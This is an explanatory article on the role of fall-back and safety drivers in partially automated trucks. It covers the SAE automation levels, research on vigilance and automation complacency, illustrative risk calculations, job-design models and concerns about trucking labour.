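# The Fall-Back Driver in Partially Automated Trucks: Attention, Takeover Time, Responsibility and the Alternatives

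## What a fall-back driver is and where the role exists

A fall-back driver is a person who sits in a truck that drives itself and who must take the wheel when the automation fails or reaches its limits. For example, on a run from Laredo to Dallas, about seven hours on the interstate, the driver brings the truck up to speed, switches on the automation and lets go of the wheel. For four hours the truck keeps its lane and its distance and overtakes slower traffic, and nothing needs her attention. Then, north of Austin, police have closed the road after a crash and are waving vehicles down an exit ramp, which the automation cannot handle. A chime and a dashboard message alert her, and she has seconds to work out what is happening and steer a loaded tractor-trailer through it.

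Many human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, think the fall-back driver's job is badly designed, as do many safety engineers and some truck makers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which job they mean. People in the trade use "safety driver", "operator" and "observer" loosely, and a decisive objection to one of these jobs may not apply to another.

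### The driving task and the levels

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It is based on the driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

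The SAE levels sort automation by how much of the driving task the system performs and by who or what must respond when it cannot continue. At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but the human still watches the road and corrects the system. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. Level 3 and Level 4 differ in the fallback, which is the response to a failure or to conditions the system was not built for. At Level 3 a human must provide the fallback, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to provide it alone. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but has no limit on where the vehicle can drive.

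For every level below 5, those limits make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on prescribed roads. If that truck is still driving at dusk, it needs help even though nothing has broken.

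When a Level 3 system detects that it has a fault or is about to leave its domain, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). It must then keep driving for "at least several seconds"; the 2021 edition gives no firmer figure. The human either continues driving manually or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked on the shoulder. Some Level 3 systems can reach the shoulder unaided when there is a clear one. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided whenever the need arises.

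The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September with plainer one-line summaries. Level 3 is now summarized as automated driving with "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE International warns that the summaries are not the definitions, but this one shows that, on paper, the Level 3 human does not have to watch the road, which critics of the role often overlook.

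Under the 2021 edition, this person, the "fallback-ready user", should be receptive. SAE International explains the term with the example of a person who notices a telephone ringing without having been listening for it. If a front tyre bursts and the vehicle lurches to the left, the fallback-ready user should feel it and take over even without a request, but she isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

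This leaves silent failures uncovered, meaning those in which the automation makes a mistake without warning the driver. For example, it might misread a lane closure and drive on, with no alert and nothing the driver could feel through the seat. At Level 3 the system monitors its own performance, so the driver has no assigned duty to catch mistakes the system misses. A driver who wants to be safe against silent failures has to watch the road anyway, which is the driver's job at Level 2.

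### Who must notice and who must act

Five other people are easily mistaken for a fall-back driver. The comparison below sets out, for all six roles, who has to notice that something is wrong and who has to act on it.

| Role | Who must notice a failure | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall-back driver at Level 3 | The automation, for its own faults and limits; the driver, for takeover requests and evident vehicle failures | The driver, within the time the system allows |
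| Level 2 driver | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once |
| Test driver of a Level 4 prototype | The test driver, alongside the automation | The test driver, whenever the prototype does not cope |
| Observer with no driving duty | The automation | The automation |
| Off-duty driver resting in a Level 4 truck | The automation | The automation, which stops the truck safely if it must |
| Remote assistant | The automation, which then calls for help | The automation, which keeps driving while the assistant advises |

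The system's design determines these roles, regardless of how the person behaves. A Level 2 driver who stares at a phone is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, though neither is doing what the role requires. The table therefore lists what each person is supposed to do and doesn't show whether people can keep doing it for hours.

SAE classes an observer with no driving duty as a passenger, whichever seat he occupies. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has carried such observers. A driver resting in a Level 4 truck is also a passenger while the automation is on. The truck may prompt him to take over as the motorway ends, but he can ignore the prompt and keep sleeping, and the truck must then reach a minimal risk condition without him. If he asks for control in the middle of a tight bend, the truck may delay giving it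 to him. A Level 3 system, however, must hand over control immediately when the human asks for it, because she may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part.

A remote assistant gives information or advice from outside the vehicle. In SAE International's example, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver, not a remote assistant, and can be the fall-back for a Level 3 vehicle with nobody at the wheel.

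SAE International classifies a prototype by what its designers intend the finished system to do. A truck designed for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even if the company does not yet trust it and has a test driver watch the road and intervene. Richard Beyer, an engineering executive at the brake supplier Bendix, took a different view in Transport Topics' 2018 article *Defining Driver Responsibility When Trucks Begin to Drive Themselves*. He said Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes "are really Level 2" because he was thinking of sensors that go blank in bad weather.

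Both positions make sense if the truck and the person are classified separately. The truck is designed for Level 4, but the person in it has the duties of a Level 2 driver, including constant watching, and on some trucks also receives takeover requests. Starsky Robotics, a start-up of the time, told Transport Topics that its test trucks signalled the driver in the cab to take over, much as a Level 3 vehicle would, although it was working towards trucks that could pull off the road by themselves. A test driver is therefore a fall-back driver in the ordinary sense, whatever the truck's level, but has to watch more closely than SAE's fallback-ready user. The test driver must also catch failures that the system gives no warning of, a task that nobody is assigned at Level 3.

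### The role in trucking in late 2026

No Level 3 heavy truck appears to be on sale as of October 2026, though there is less evidence for China and Japan than for Europe and the United States. The Level 3 role does exist in cars. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) lists three manufacturers that had brought such a system to market: Honda in Japan, Mercedes-Benz in Germany and two US states, and BMW in Germany. All three systems were for slow traffic on divided highways, at no more than about 60 km/h. If the driver ignores the takeover request, the Mercedes and the BMW stop in their lane, while the Honda tries to move to the outermost lane or the shoulder. Stopping in lane is much less acceptable for a tractor-trailer on an open interstate than for a car in a traffic jam.

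The role may be shrinking even in cars. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, note that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, costly hardware and a narrow operational design domain. The United Nations rule under which countries approve these systems now extends to heavy vehicles, so in at least some countries regulation does not explain why trucks lack them.

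Another reason is that a Level 3 truck would save a haulage company in the United States very little on labour. A licensed operator must be at the controls and the limits on driving hours still apply, according to *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), from the federal truck-safety regulator, FMCSA. Jason Roycht of the supplier Bosch told Transport Topics that the industry saw its business benefit at Levels 4 and 5. Beyer called Level 3 "not super practical", and Starsky's chief technology officer, Kartik Tiwari, thought that handing control back to a driver unexpectedly was futile and unsafe. The analyst Richard Bishop disagreed in part. He thought a Level 3 truck could be worthwhile in traffic jams, where speeds are low and the driver could do paperwork or rest, especially if regulators stopped counting that time as driving. Eight years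 later, nobody seems to have built a product on his idea.

Nearly all fall-back drivers in trucks work in Level 4 development programmes. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in September 2026 that the developer Kodiak had begun hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel. On its Dallas–Houston route, Kodiak carries what it calls a safety observer, whom it plans to remove by the end of 2026. Kodiak says its trucks complete the run without the observer taking control. This implies that the observer could take control, and perhaps should. If so, the observer is a fall-back driver and the title is misleading.

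Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, is at an earlier stage. According to FleetOwner's *Daimler Truck delivers latest iteration of autonomous-ready truck platform to Torc*, its test routes include Laredo to Dallas, and the two companies want Level 4 trucks on the US market by 2027. The trade site Kamyonum reports that Torc has run a truck without a safety driver on a closed track but has not announced freight runs without one on public roads. Trucks without a fall-back driver need backup systems, and Daimler Truck builds Torc's trucks with redundant braking and steering so that a single fault does not disable the automation. Isuzu and the developer Gatik plan a dedicated Level 4 truck factory by 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Isuzu, Gatik to Build Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. In China, the truck maker Sany and the developer Pony.ai expected to start commercial operation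 in 2026 with the truck described in S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Sany Group and Pony.ai unveil fourth-generation autonomous heavy-duty truck*.

Of the neighbouring roles, Level 2 driving will probably grow the most. Roycht doubted in 2018 that anyone could justify the cost of Level 2 in a truck for a little extra comfort. *Autonomous Trucking*, a University of California white paper based on a literature review and expert interviews, now predicts that partial automation will spread faster than driverless operation. SAE defines remote assistants as serving vehicles in driverless operation, so their number in trucking will rise with the number of driverless trucks. The role of a driver who sleeps in the bunk while a Level 4 truck drives itself is still mostly an idea.

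### The argument against the role

Critics of the fall-back role put their case in different ways, but most versions rest on five premises.

1. The automation rarely fails or reaches its limits.
2. People attend poorly to events that rarely happen.
3. When the event comes, the driver has little time to recover control.
4. Other people still hold the driver responsible for the outcome.
5. Better arrangements exist.

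Failures are rare, people struggle to stay attentive, and there is little time to take over, so the driver will often be unable to do what the job requires. Holding the driver responsible makes this unfair as well as unsafe. The argument also needs the claim that better arrangements exist, because a poor job may still be the best one available.

Each premise can be disputed, beginning with the premise that takeover requests are rare. Bazilinskyy and colleagues expect regular handovers from the car systems approved under the United Nations rule, because bad weather, roadworks, tunnels and merges are all outside the operational design domain. A driver who gets a takeover request every half hour does not spend long periods monitoring with nothing to do. The premise fits a mature truck on a familiar motorway much better, and requests there become rarer as the technology improves.

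The same study offers a little evidence against the concern about attention. Eight professional Dutch driving assessors sat at a dummy wheel in the back of a car, in real traffic jams, while a hidden human driver played the part of the automation. They were allowed to take their eyes off the road but generally kept watching it. However, they were experts on a short ride, and the researchers had asked them to describe aloud what they saw, which must have helped them stay alert. By contrast, Hua and colleagues cite studies that documented users sleeping, leaving the driver's seat or driving under the influence. Under SAE's definition, a Level 3 driver only has to respond to an alarm, so poor vigilance counts less clearly against that role than against the test driver's job, where it is a serious problem.

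The time a driver has to take over, called the time budget, runs from the takeover request to the moment when the driver must be in control to avoid harm. Hua and colleagues report earlier suggestions that about 7 seconds may be enough, a United Nations minimum of 10 seconds, and no universally accepted threshold. All of this mainly concerns cars. Designers can lengthen the budget for limits they can foresee, such as the end of a mapped road, but not for a sensor that fails without notice.

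The SAE levels do not determine legal or moral responsibility. SAE International describes its roles as technical rather than legal, so a driver's duty to take over does not by itself determine who is at fault when she fails to do so.

The obvious candidate for a better arrangement is a Level 4 truck that needs nobody in the cab, but in late 2026 Kodiak and Torc are still working towards it with people on board. A company can decide not to sell trucks that rely on a fall-back driver and still depend on fall-back drivers for years while it develops a truck that doesn't need one.

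## Why people watch poorly for rare failures

Critics who say that people pay poor attention to rare events may mean any of four problems. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, with or without automation. This is called the vigilance decrement. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that vigilance declines within fifteen minutes, and sometimes within five, in work such as air traffic control and long-distance driving. Researchers disagree about why. Some think watchers are under-stimulated and their attention drifts, while others think watching is hard mental work that wears them down. A 2008 review by Warm and colleagues, which Calvert and colleagues summarize, favoured the second explanation.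 If that explanation is right, making the cab quieter and more comfortable won't help much.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been working. It depends on the system's record rather than on how long the driver has been driving, so even a fully rested driver can be complacent at the start of a shift. The first-failure effect is an especially poor response to the first failure after a faultless run. People should respond better to later failures because they have learned that the system can fail.

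Being out of the loop is a state rather than a cause. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses Merat and colleagues' definition. A driver is in the loop when she physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation, and on the loop when she only monitors. If she isn't monitoring, she is out of the loop, even with her hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum.

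Suppose a truck misreads a lane closure and gives no warning. After three hours of watching, its driver may spot the cones late, an effect called the vigilance decrement. She may have stopped checking how the truck handles roadworks because it has handled forty of them well, which is called complacency. If she has never seen it fail, she may hesitate when it does. If she was reading, she is out of the loop and must work out which lanes are free before she can respond.

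### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the later work goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on earlier studies rather than an experiment of her own to argue that automation can make the human operator's problems worse.

The argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are monitoring the automation and, when it goes wrong, either taking over or calling someone who can.

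Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. He also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once has no time for that. The automation usually needs help when something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than average even though he is likely to have less.

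Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working, and the operator won't watch it well if it has worked for a long time. And if designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily judge whether those decisions are right.

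Two of her conclusions matter a good deal for trucks. The first is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because everyday work no longer gives the operator any practice. The second depends on how fast a process fails. If it can safely keep running for several minutes, the operator has time to think and shut it down. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Engineers should not build the process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A truck at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so some of its failures will be of this second kind.

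"Impossible" is probably too strong, though. A vigilance decrement lowers the chance that a person notices something, but does not bring it to zero.

### The monitoring experiments

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America measured complacency directly in an experiment with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel levels and supervise four gauges, all at the same time. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The automation corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The researchers told them beforehand that the automation was not completely reliable.

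For one group, the automation had constant reliability, catching either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every block. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups performed about equally in the first ten minutes, but after that the constant group did significantly worse. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

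Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern with 40 people, with the gap appearing after about twenty minutes. They also found that people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This complicates criticism of the fall-back role, because a test driver who only has to watch the road is more like those people than the ones who had three tasks. Complacency may partly depend on how people divide their limited attention.

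The comparison is limited because even the better automation in the 1992 set-up missed two faults every ten minutes, far more often than a mature truck's would. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested monitoring for a single failure. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, cite that experiment to support their claim that people are ineffective at watching for the conditions that automation can't handle.

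A simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020), which Green describes in *Death By Uber 3*, is a closer parallel to driving. When the simulated car failed to detect some pedestrians who stepped into its path, the people supervising it stayed alert and avoided collisions. In a later set of trials, the car detected every pedestrian until the last one, and most of the supervised cars hit that pedestrian. Green cites this while defending a test driver, but the result is what complacency research would predict.

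### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

These experiments all treat the problem as one of noticing, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that noticing may not be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, each supervised a highly reliable self-steering car as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

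In the first experiment, 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise and no reminders, and the car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so the driver had to act. Drivers who looked away too much got reminders. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their duty to supervise, and another 60 had classroom training on the car's limitations about a week beforehand. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

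Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed videos of these 76 drivers to establish when each one reacted. Holding the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and none of them braked. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, compared with 25 of the 55 who didn't crash. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their ratings.

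Victor and colleagues explain that the drivers crashed because they saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One who hit the bag recalled being about to steer but thinking the car would do it. This is different from a lapse of vigilance, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze would not detect it.

The experiment with the two-page manual also tested the first-failure effect. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. If people mainly struggle with the first failure, more than 11 should have coped with the second. But when nobody intervened in the drift, the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have reassured those drivers, and 16 people are too few to settle much.

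The 28% figure is not an estimate for real roads. The track had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, a safety driver sat in the back, and two of the drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers facing a real wreck might react sooner. But Green, following De Winter and colleagues, points out that people in such tests know researchers are watching them and that the sessions are short. Someone who has supervised the same truck for six months could well do worse.

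### Does better automation help if the driver gets worse?

If automation improves while the person supervising it becomes less alert, the two effects could cancel out. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how.

Suppose a driver covers 100,000 miles a year in a truck whose automation has one critical failure per 50,000 miles. A critical failure is one that leads to harm unless the driver takes over. She meets two such failures a year. If she misses 5% of them, the expected number of missed failures is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Now suppose the automation becomes ten times more reliable, so she meets 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. If she has grown so unused to intervening that she misses half of them, the expected number of missed failures is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, the same as before.

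| Miles per critical failure | Failures met per year | Share missed | Missed per year | Caught per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 500,000 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 500,000 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.02 | 100% | 0.02 | 0 |

The gain from more reliable automation disappears only if the share of failures the driver misses grows by the same factor as the reliability. That share can't exceed 100%, so a driver who starts by missing 5% can get at most twenty times worse. Once the automation fails less than one-twentieth as often, the number of missed failures must fall even if she misses every one. Total risk can fall well before that point, because the automation may also prevent crashes that a person driving manually would have caused.

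The last column gives the number of harmful events the driver prevents each year, which helps show whether the job makes sense. The number is 1.9 in the first row and only 0.1 in the third. In the third row she still halves the number of failures that end badly, but her employer pays for ten years of watching for each event she prevents.

The existing experiments provide little evidence on whether the share of misses rises from 5% to 50% or only from 5% to 8%. In the 1992 study, people whose automation always caught 14 of 16 faults monitored no worse than those whose automation always caught 9 of 16, which surprised the researchers. The experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that a big change comes between automation that sometimes fails and automation that never seems to. Victor and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work, which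 associates more automation with better routine performance but poorer recovery when something goes wrong. The meta-analysis concerns how much of the task people automate, rather than how often the automation fails.

Failures in a truck would also be far rarer than a laboratory can easily reproduce. In the 1992 study, people with the better automation had to intervene twelve times an hour. At an average of 50 mph, the driver in the first row would meet one critical failure per 1,000 hours, or one per 10,000 hours after the tenfold improvement.

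### What changes at Level 3

Most of this evidence concerns Level 2, where the human must detect the failure. Simulator research on cars is consistent with it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers responded to hazards later, and had less time to spare before a collision, when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. The introduction to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites earlier studies that suggest likely reasons. In hands-off Level 2 driving, people's gaze is more scattered, and they look less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas. Canellas and Haga consider the Level 2 driver's job a clear case of Bainbridge's leftover tasks. They compare it to working with a teammate who has all the instructions and may stop at any moment without notice, leaving you to finish.

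Level 3 systems use an alarm to alert the driver when a response is needed, which is close to the remedy Bainbridge proposed. She wrote that operators need artificial assistance, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", whenever they must notice a rare event quickly. A loud chime is much easier to notice than a truck edging towards a row of cones. Pipkorn and colleagues predict that a warning would have made the drivers on the Volvo track respond earlier, though they did not test this.

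Louw et al. (2016) offer some evidence that attention can return quickly. They had 75 car drivers use Level 2 automation and took them out of the loop to different degrees, for example by hiding the road behind simulated fog or giving them an extra task. When the drivers were then asked to attend to a developing event, the groups looked in different places at first, but these differences disappeared within a second, and crash outcomes did not differ between groups. This suggests that once drivers are called back, how far out of the loop they were may matter less than one would expect. It doesn't show that being out of the loop is harmless, because all five groups had been using automation.

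The vigilance objection is weaker at Level 3, but how much weaker depends on how many of its failures the system announces. Suppose, again for illustration, that a truck has two critical failures a year and announces 90% of them, and that the driver misses 2% of the announced failures and 80% of the silent ones. The driver would then be expected to miss 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.2 failures a year. More than four-fifths of these misses would come from silent failures, although only one failure in ten is silent. Training the driver to respond better to the chime would therefore barely change the total, and engineers would gain far more by making the system better at detecting its own failures.

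Bainbridge's points about skill and working knowledge also apply to Level 3. A takeover request alerts the driver that she must act, but she still has to find out what is around the truck and then handle the situation with skills she may not have used for weeks. The time this takes in a heavy truck is a separate question from whether she was watching.

The Level 2 evidence is more relevant to today's trucks, which have test drivers. A truck that usually gives a warning may even make these drivers watch less carefully. Calvert and colleagues report that people supervising automation can come to attend to its alerts rather than to the situations that trigger them, and a test driver who has always heard a chime before trouble has some reason to wait for one.

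### Are professional drivers different?

Truck drivers already drive monotonous roads for a living, and employers can select and train them for it. Tests on Volvo's office staff and flight-simulator volunteers may therefore not predict well how truck drivers would perform.

But even on a dull road, a driver without automation has to steer. Calvert and colleagues describe research by Saxby and colleagues that separates active fatigue, which comes from continuous steering and adjusting, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring with little or nothing to do. Only passive fatigue reduced people's ability to brake or steer in an emergency. Years of manual long-haul driving mostly accustom a driver to active fatigue, so that experience may not prepare her well for supervising automation.

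The experience of train and bus drivers is not very reassuring either. Calvert and colleagues note that many incidents in which trains pass a stop signal result from fatigue or sleepiness, although train companies test applicants for a wide range of aptitudes. They also cite a simulator study of 25 professional bus drivers by Brookhuis and de Waard, who concluded that an ordinary licence should not cover automated vehicles without thorough preparation. DEKRA's *Automation in the road goods transport sector* (2018), a commentary from the German vehicle-inspection company, makes a similar case for trucks and calls for vigilance tests for drivers who use partially or highly automated systems. Selection could help if some people are better at staying vigilant than others, as DEKRA's proposal implies.

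Training is less certain to help. On the Volvo track, 16 of the 60 drivers who had classroom training hit the obstacle (27%), against 5 of the 16 who had only read the manual (31%), which is not a detectable difference with so few drivers. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training, as one of several standard remedies that can worsen the problem they are meant to reduce. For instance, a course on how well a truck copes might raise drivers' trust in it, and on the track only drivers with high trust hit the obstacle.

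However, a single classroom session is a weak test of professional training. Bainbridge thought operators needed to practise on simulators, including on faults they had not seen before. Parasuraman's variable-reliability group performed better, which gives some reason to think people stay more alert when a system's behaviour keeps changing. A haulage company could rehearse rare failures with its drivers every month, which no car maker can do with its customers.

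None of the experiments described here followed professional truck drivers through months of uneventful shifts, so it is unknown how much better they are at watching than other people. Being paid to watch does not guarantee that someone will watch well. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was employed to supervise it and, according to Green, had already driven the same route 72 times.

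## What makes a job well or badly designed

Critics of the fall-back role often complain that the driver will fail to take over when needed and that the job would be miserable. These problems can occur separately. A driver who enjoys reading novels in a moving truck might be useless when a takeover request comes, and one who handles every request perfectly might hate the work.

We can call a job badly designed if a competent, trained and willing person who does it as intended will often fail at it, or will be worse off after a year or two. This definition excludes failures caused by careless hiring. Research on job design mostly concerns whether the worker will be worse off, but this affects safety too, because good drivers can leave a job they dislike and the company may replace them with worse ones.

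### Hackman and Oldham's five characteristics

The best-known model of job design comes from Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, who tested it on 658 employees. They wanted to know when the work itself motivates people to do it well. In their model, people need to find the work meaningful, feel responsible for how it turns out and know the results. Five characteristics of a job produce these states:

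- **Skill variety** is the range of different skills the job uses.
- **Task identity** is the extent to which the worker completes a whole piece of work from start to finish.
- **Task significance** is how much the work matters to other people.
- **Autonomy**, as Oldham, Hackman and Pearce define it, is freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- **Feedback** is how clearly doing the work shows the worker how well she is doing it.

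The researchers combine these into a motivating potential score:

Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

If each characteristic is rated from 1 to 5, the score runs from 1 to 125, the range given in the textbook chapter *Motivational Principles as Applied to Supervision*. The formula averages the first three ratings, so high significance can make up for low variety. It then multiplies that average by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, so a very low rating on either greatly lowers the score.

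The ratings below are illustrative guesses, not survey results.

| Characteristic | Conventional long-haul driver | Fall-back driver |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 3 | 2 |
| Task identity | 4 | 2 |
| Task significance | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback | 4 | 2 |
| Motivating potential score | 44 | about 5 |
| Simple sum | 18 | 11 |

The conventional driver takes a load from one dock to another, has some say over where she stops, and feels it at once if she enters a bend too fast. The fall-back driver's work matters just as much to everyone else on the road, but she drives only parts of the trip and can't choose when she will have to take over. She may also go for months without an event that shows whether she would cope.

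The formula gives the conventional job a score about eight times that of the fall-back job, but later research has found no support for multiplying the ratings, and adding them seems safer. The evidence for the characteristics themselves is stronger. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987), a review of nearly 200 studies, concluded that the characteristics do relate to how people feel and behave at work, though the studies disagreed about how many distinct ones there are.

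The fall-back job still scores lower if the ratings are added instead of multiplied, but the scores are closer, at 11 to 18. The choice between adding and multiplying also affects how an employer might improve the job. If the ratings multiply, raising autonomy from 1 to 2 doubles the score, and little else is worth trying first. If they add, the employer can compensate for low autonomy with more varied duties.

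A defender of the role could also dispute the autonomy score of 1. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, so if her employer lets her read, study or do paperwork on the interstate, she has more freedom in those hours than a driver who has to steer. If her autonomy score is raised to 3, her job scores 16 by the formula and 13 by the sum. Both scores are still below those of the conventional job, but the gap now depends heavily on what the employer allows.

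### Passive for hours, then suddenly demanding

Robert Karasek's 1979 demand-control model classifies a job by how much it demands of the worker, for example in pace and concentration, and how much control she has, including whether she gets to use her skills. High demands with little control make a high-strain job, which Karasek linked to stress. High demands with a lot of control make an active job, in which people learn. If both are low, the job is passive, and people may gradually lose skills and initiative. Low demands with a lot of control make a low-strain job.

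The fall-back driver's job doesn't fit neatly into any of the model's categories. Suppose she spends 11 hours on the road and has two takeovers of one minute each. Her job is passive for 658 minutes and high-strain for two. If a researcher asked her how demanding the work was in general, she would probably say "not very", and the job would count as passive in the model, even though her employer keeps her in the truck to handle the takeovers.

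A job can involve long waits and still be a good one. Firefighters wait for much of a shift, but they can train together while they wait, and they usually have a few minutes between the alarm and the fire. The fall-back driver typically waits alone and has only seconds to take over.

The test driver's job may instead be a high-strain one, even on a day when nothing happens. Her employer expects her to watch the road for the whole shift, and if Warm and colleagues are right that watching is hard mental work, she faces high demands with little control all that time.

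### Skill, boredom and cameras

Karasek and Bainbridge both give reasons to expect a fall-back driver's skills to fade. It's hard to say how fast. A review by the regulator FMCSA found very little research on automated commercial vehicles, and much of the work on automated driving concerned passenger cars.

The loss of skill would probably be uneven. A driver who takes the wheel at each end of the trip still backs into docks and drives on city streets every day. But she stops practising driving a loaded truck at highway speed, which she must do when the system asks her to take over on the interstate. If the automation drives for eight hours out of ten, she gets a fifth of her former practice, almost none of it on the interstate.

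As long as a company has to keep a qualified driver on board, it could fix part of this problem cheaply by having her drive the interstate herself one day a week. She would still need simulator practice for rare emergencies.

Boredom is harder to fix. *Do Robots Drive While Their Babysitters Sleep?*, an essay by a working trucker, points out that many drivers already struggle to pay full attention on Interstate 80 through Nebraska, even when they control the whole truck. It compares the fall-back job to "a Greyhound Bus Ride, but all alone", except that the passenger must take over immediately when something goes wrong. The trucker doubts that skilled drivers would accept the job, because most drivers the trucker knows already resent automatic transmissions, lane-control systems and electronic logs for taking control away from them. This is one trucker's opinion, but there is a real risk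 that the job would put off the people best able to do it.

Employers can use cameras to check that a bored driver is watching the road. But some drivers on Volvo's test track crashed while looking at the obstacle, so monitored drivers would give up privacy and some autonomy for what may be a modest safety gain. At Level 3, employers would have less reason to track a driver's gaze and more reason to check that she is awake and in her seat.

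### Viscelli's warning

The sociologist Steve Viscelli argues in *Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels?"* (2020) that automation could make trucking jobs worse, and that public policy will decide whether it does. He spent three years discussing self-driving trucks with developers, trucking companies, drivers, union officials and others.

His argument begins in 1980, when the Carter administration deregulated trucking. Companies then competed harder on price and made drivers bear the cost of delays by paying them by the mile and not for waiting. Satellite-linked computers let managers track and direct drivers on the road. Automatic transmissions later opened the job to people with little experience, and large firms could charge less by using drivers with six months' experience instead of veterans. In the 1970s the average trucker earned more than $100,000 a year in 2020 dollars. By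 2020, drivers at the companies most likely to automate earned about half that.

Viscelli then compares two ways of using self-driving trucks. In the "exit-to-exit" model, trucks drive themselves along the interstate with nobody on board, and local drivers haul the trailers to and from the interstate. Companies would have to pay for transfer yards and extra trucks, but more drivers could work near home. In the "autopilot" model, one driver stays with the truck for the whole trip. She does the local driving, fuels the truck, deals with customers and answers an alarm if the automation needs help.

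He expects companies to prefer autopilot unless policy makes it expensive. Autopilot would take over the high-speed driving and split the driver's day into short stretches of local driving and other chores. Companies would have even less reason to raise pay to attract skilled people. He fears that drivers would become "poorly paid attendants to robots", with cramped quarters and little sleep.
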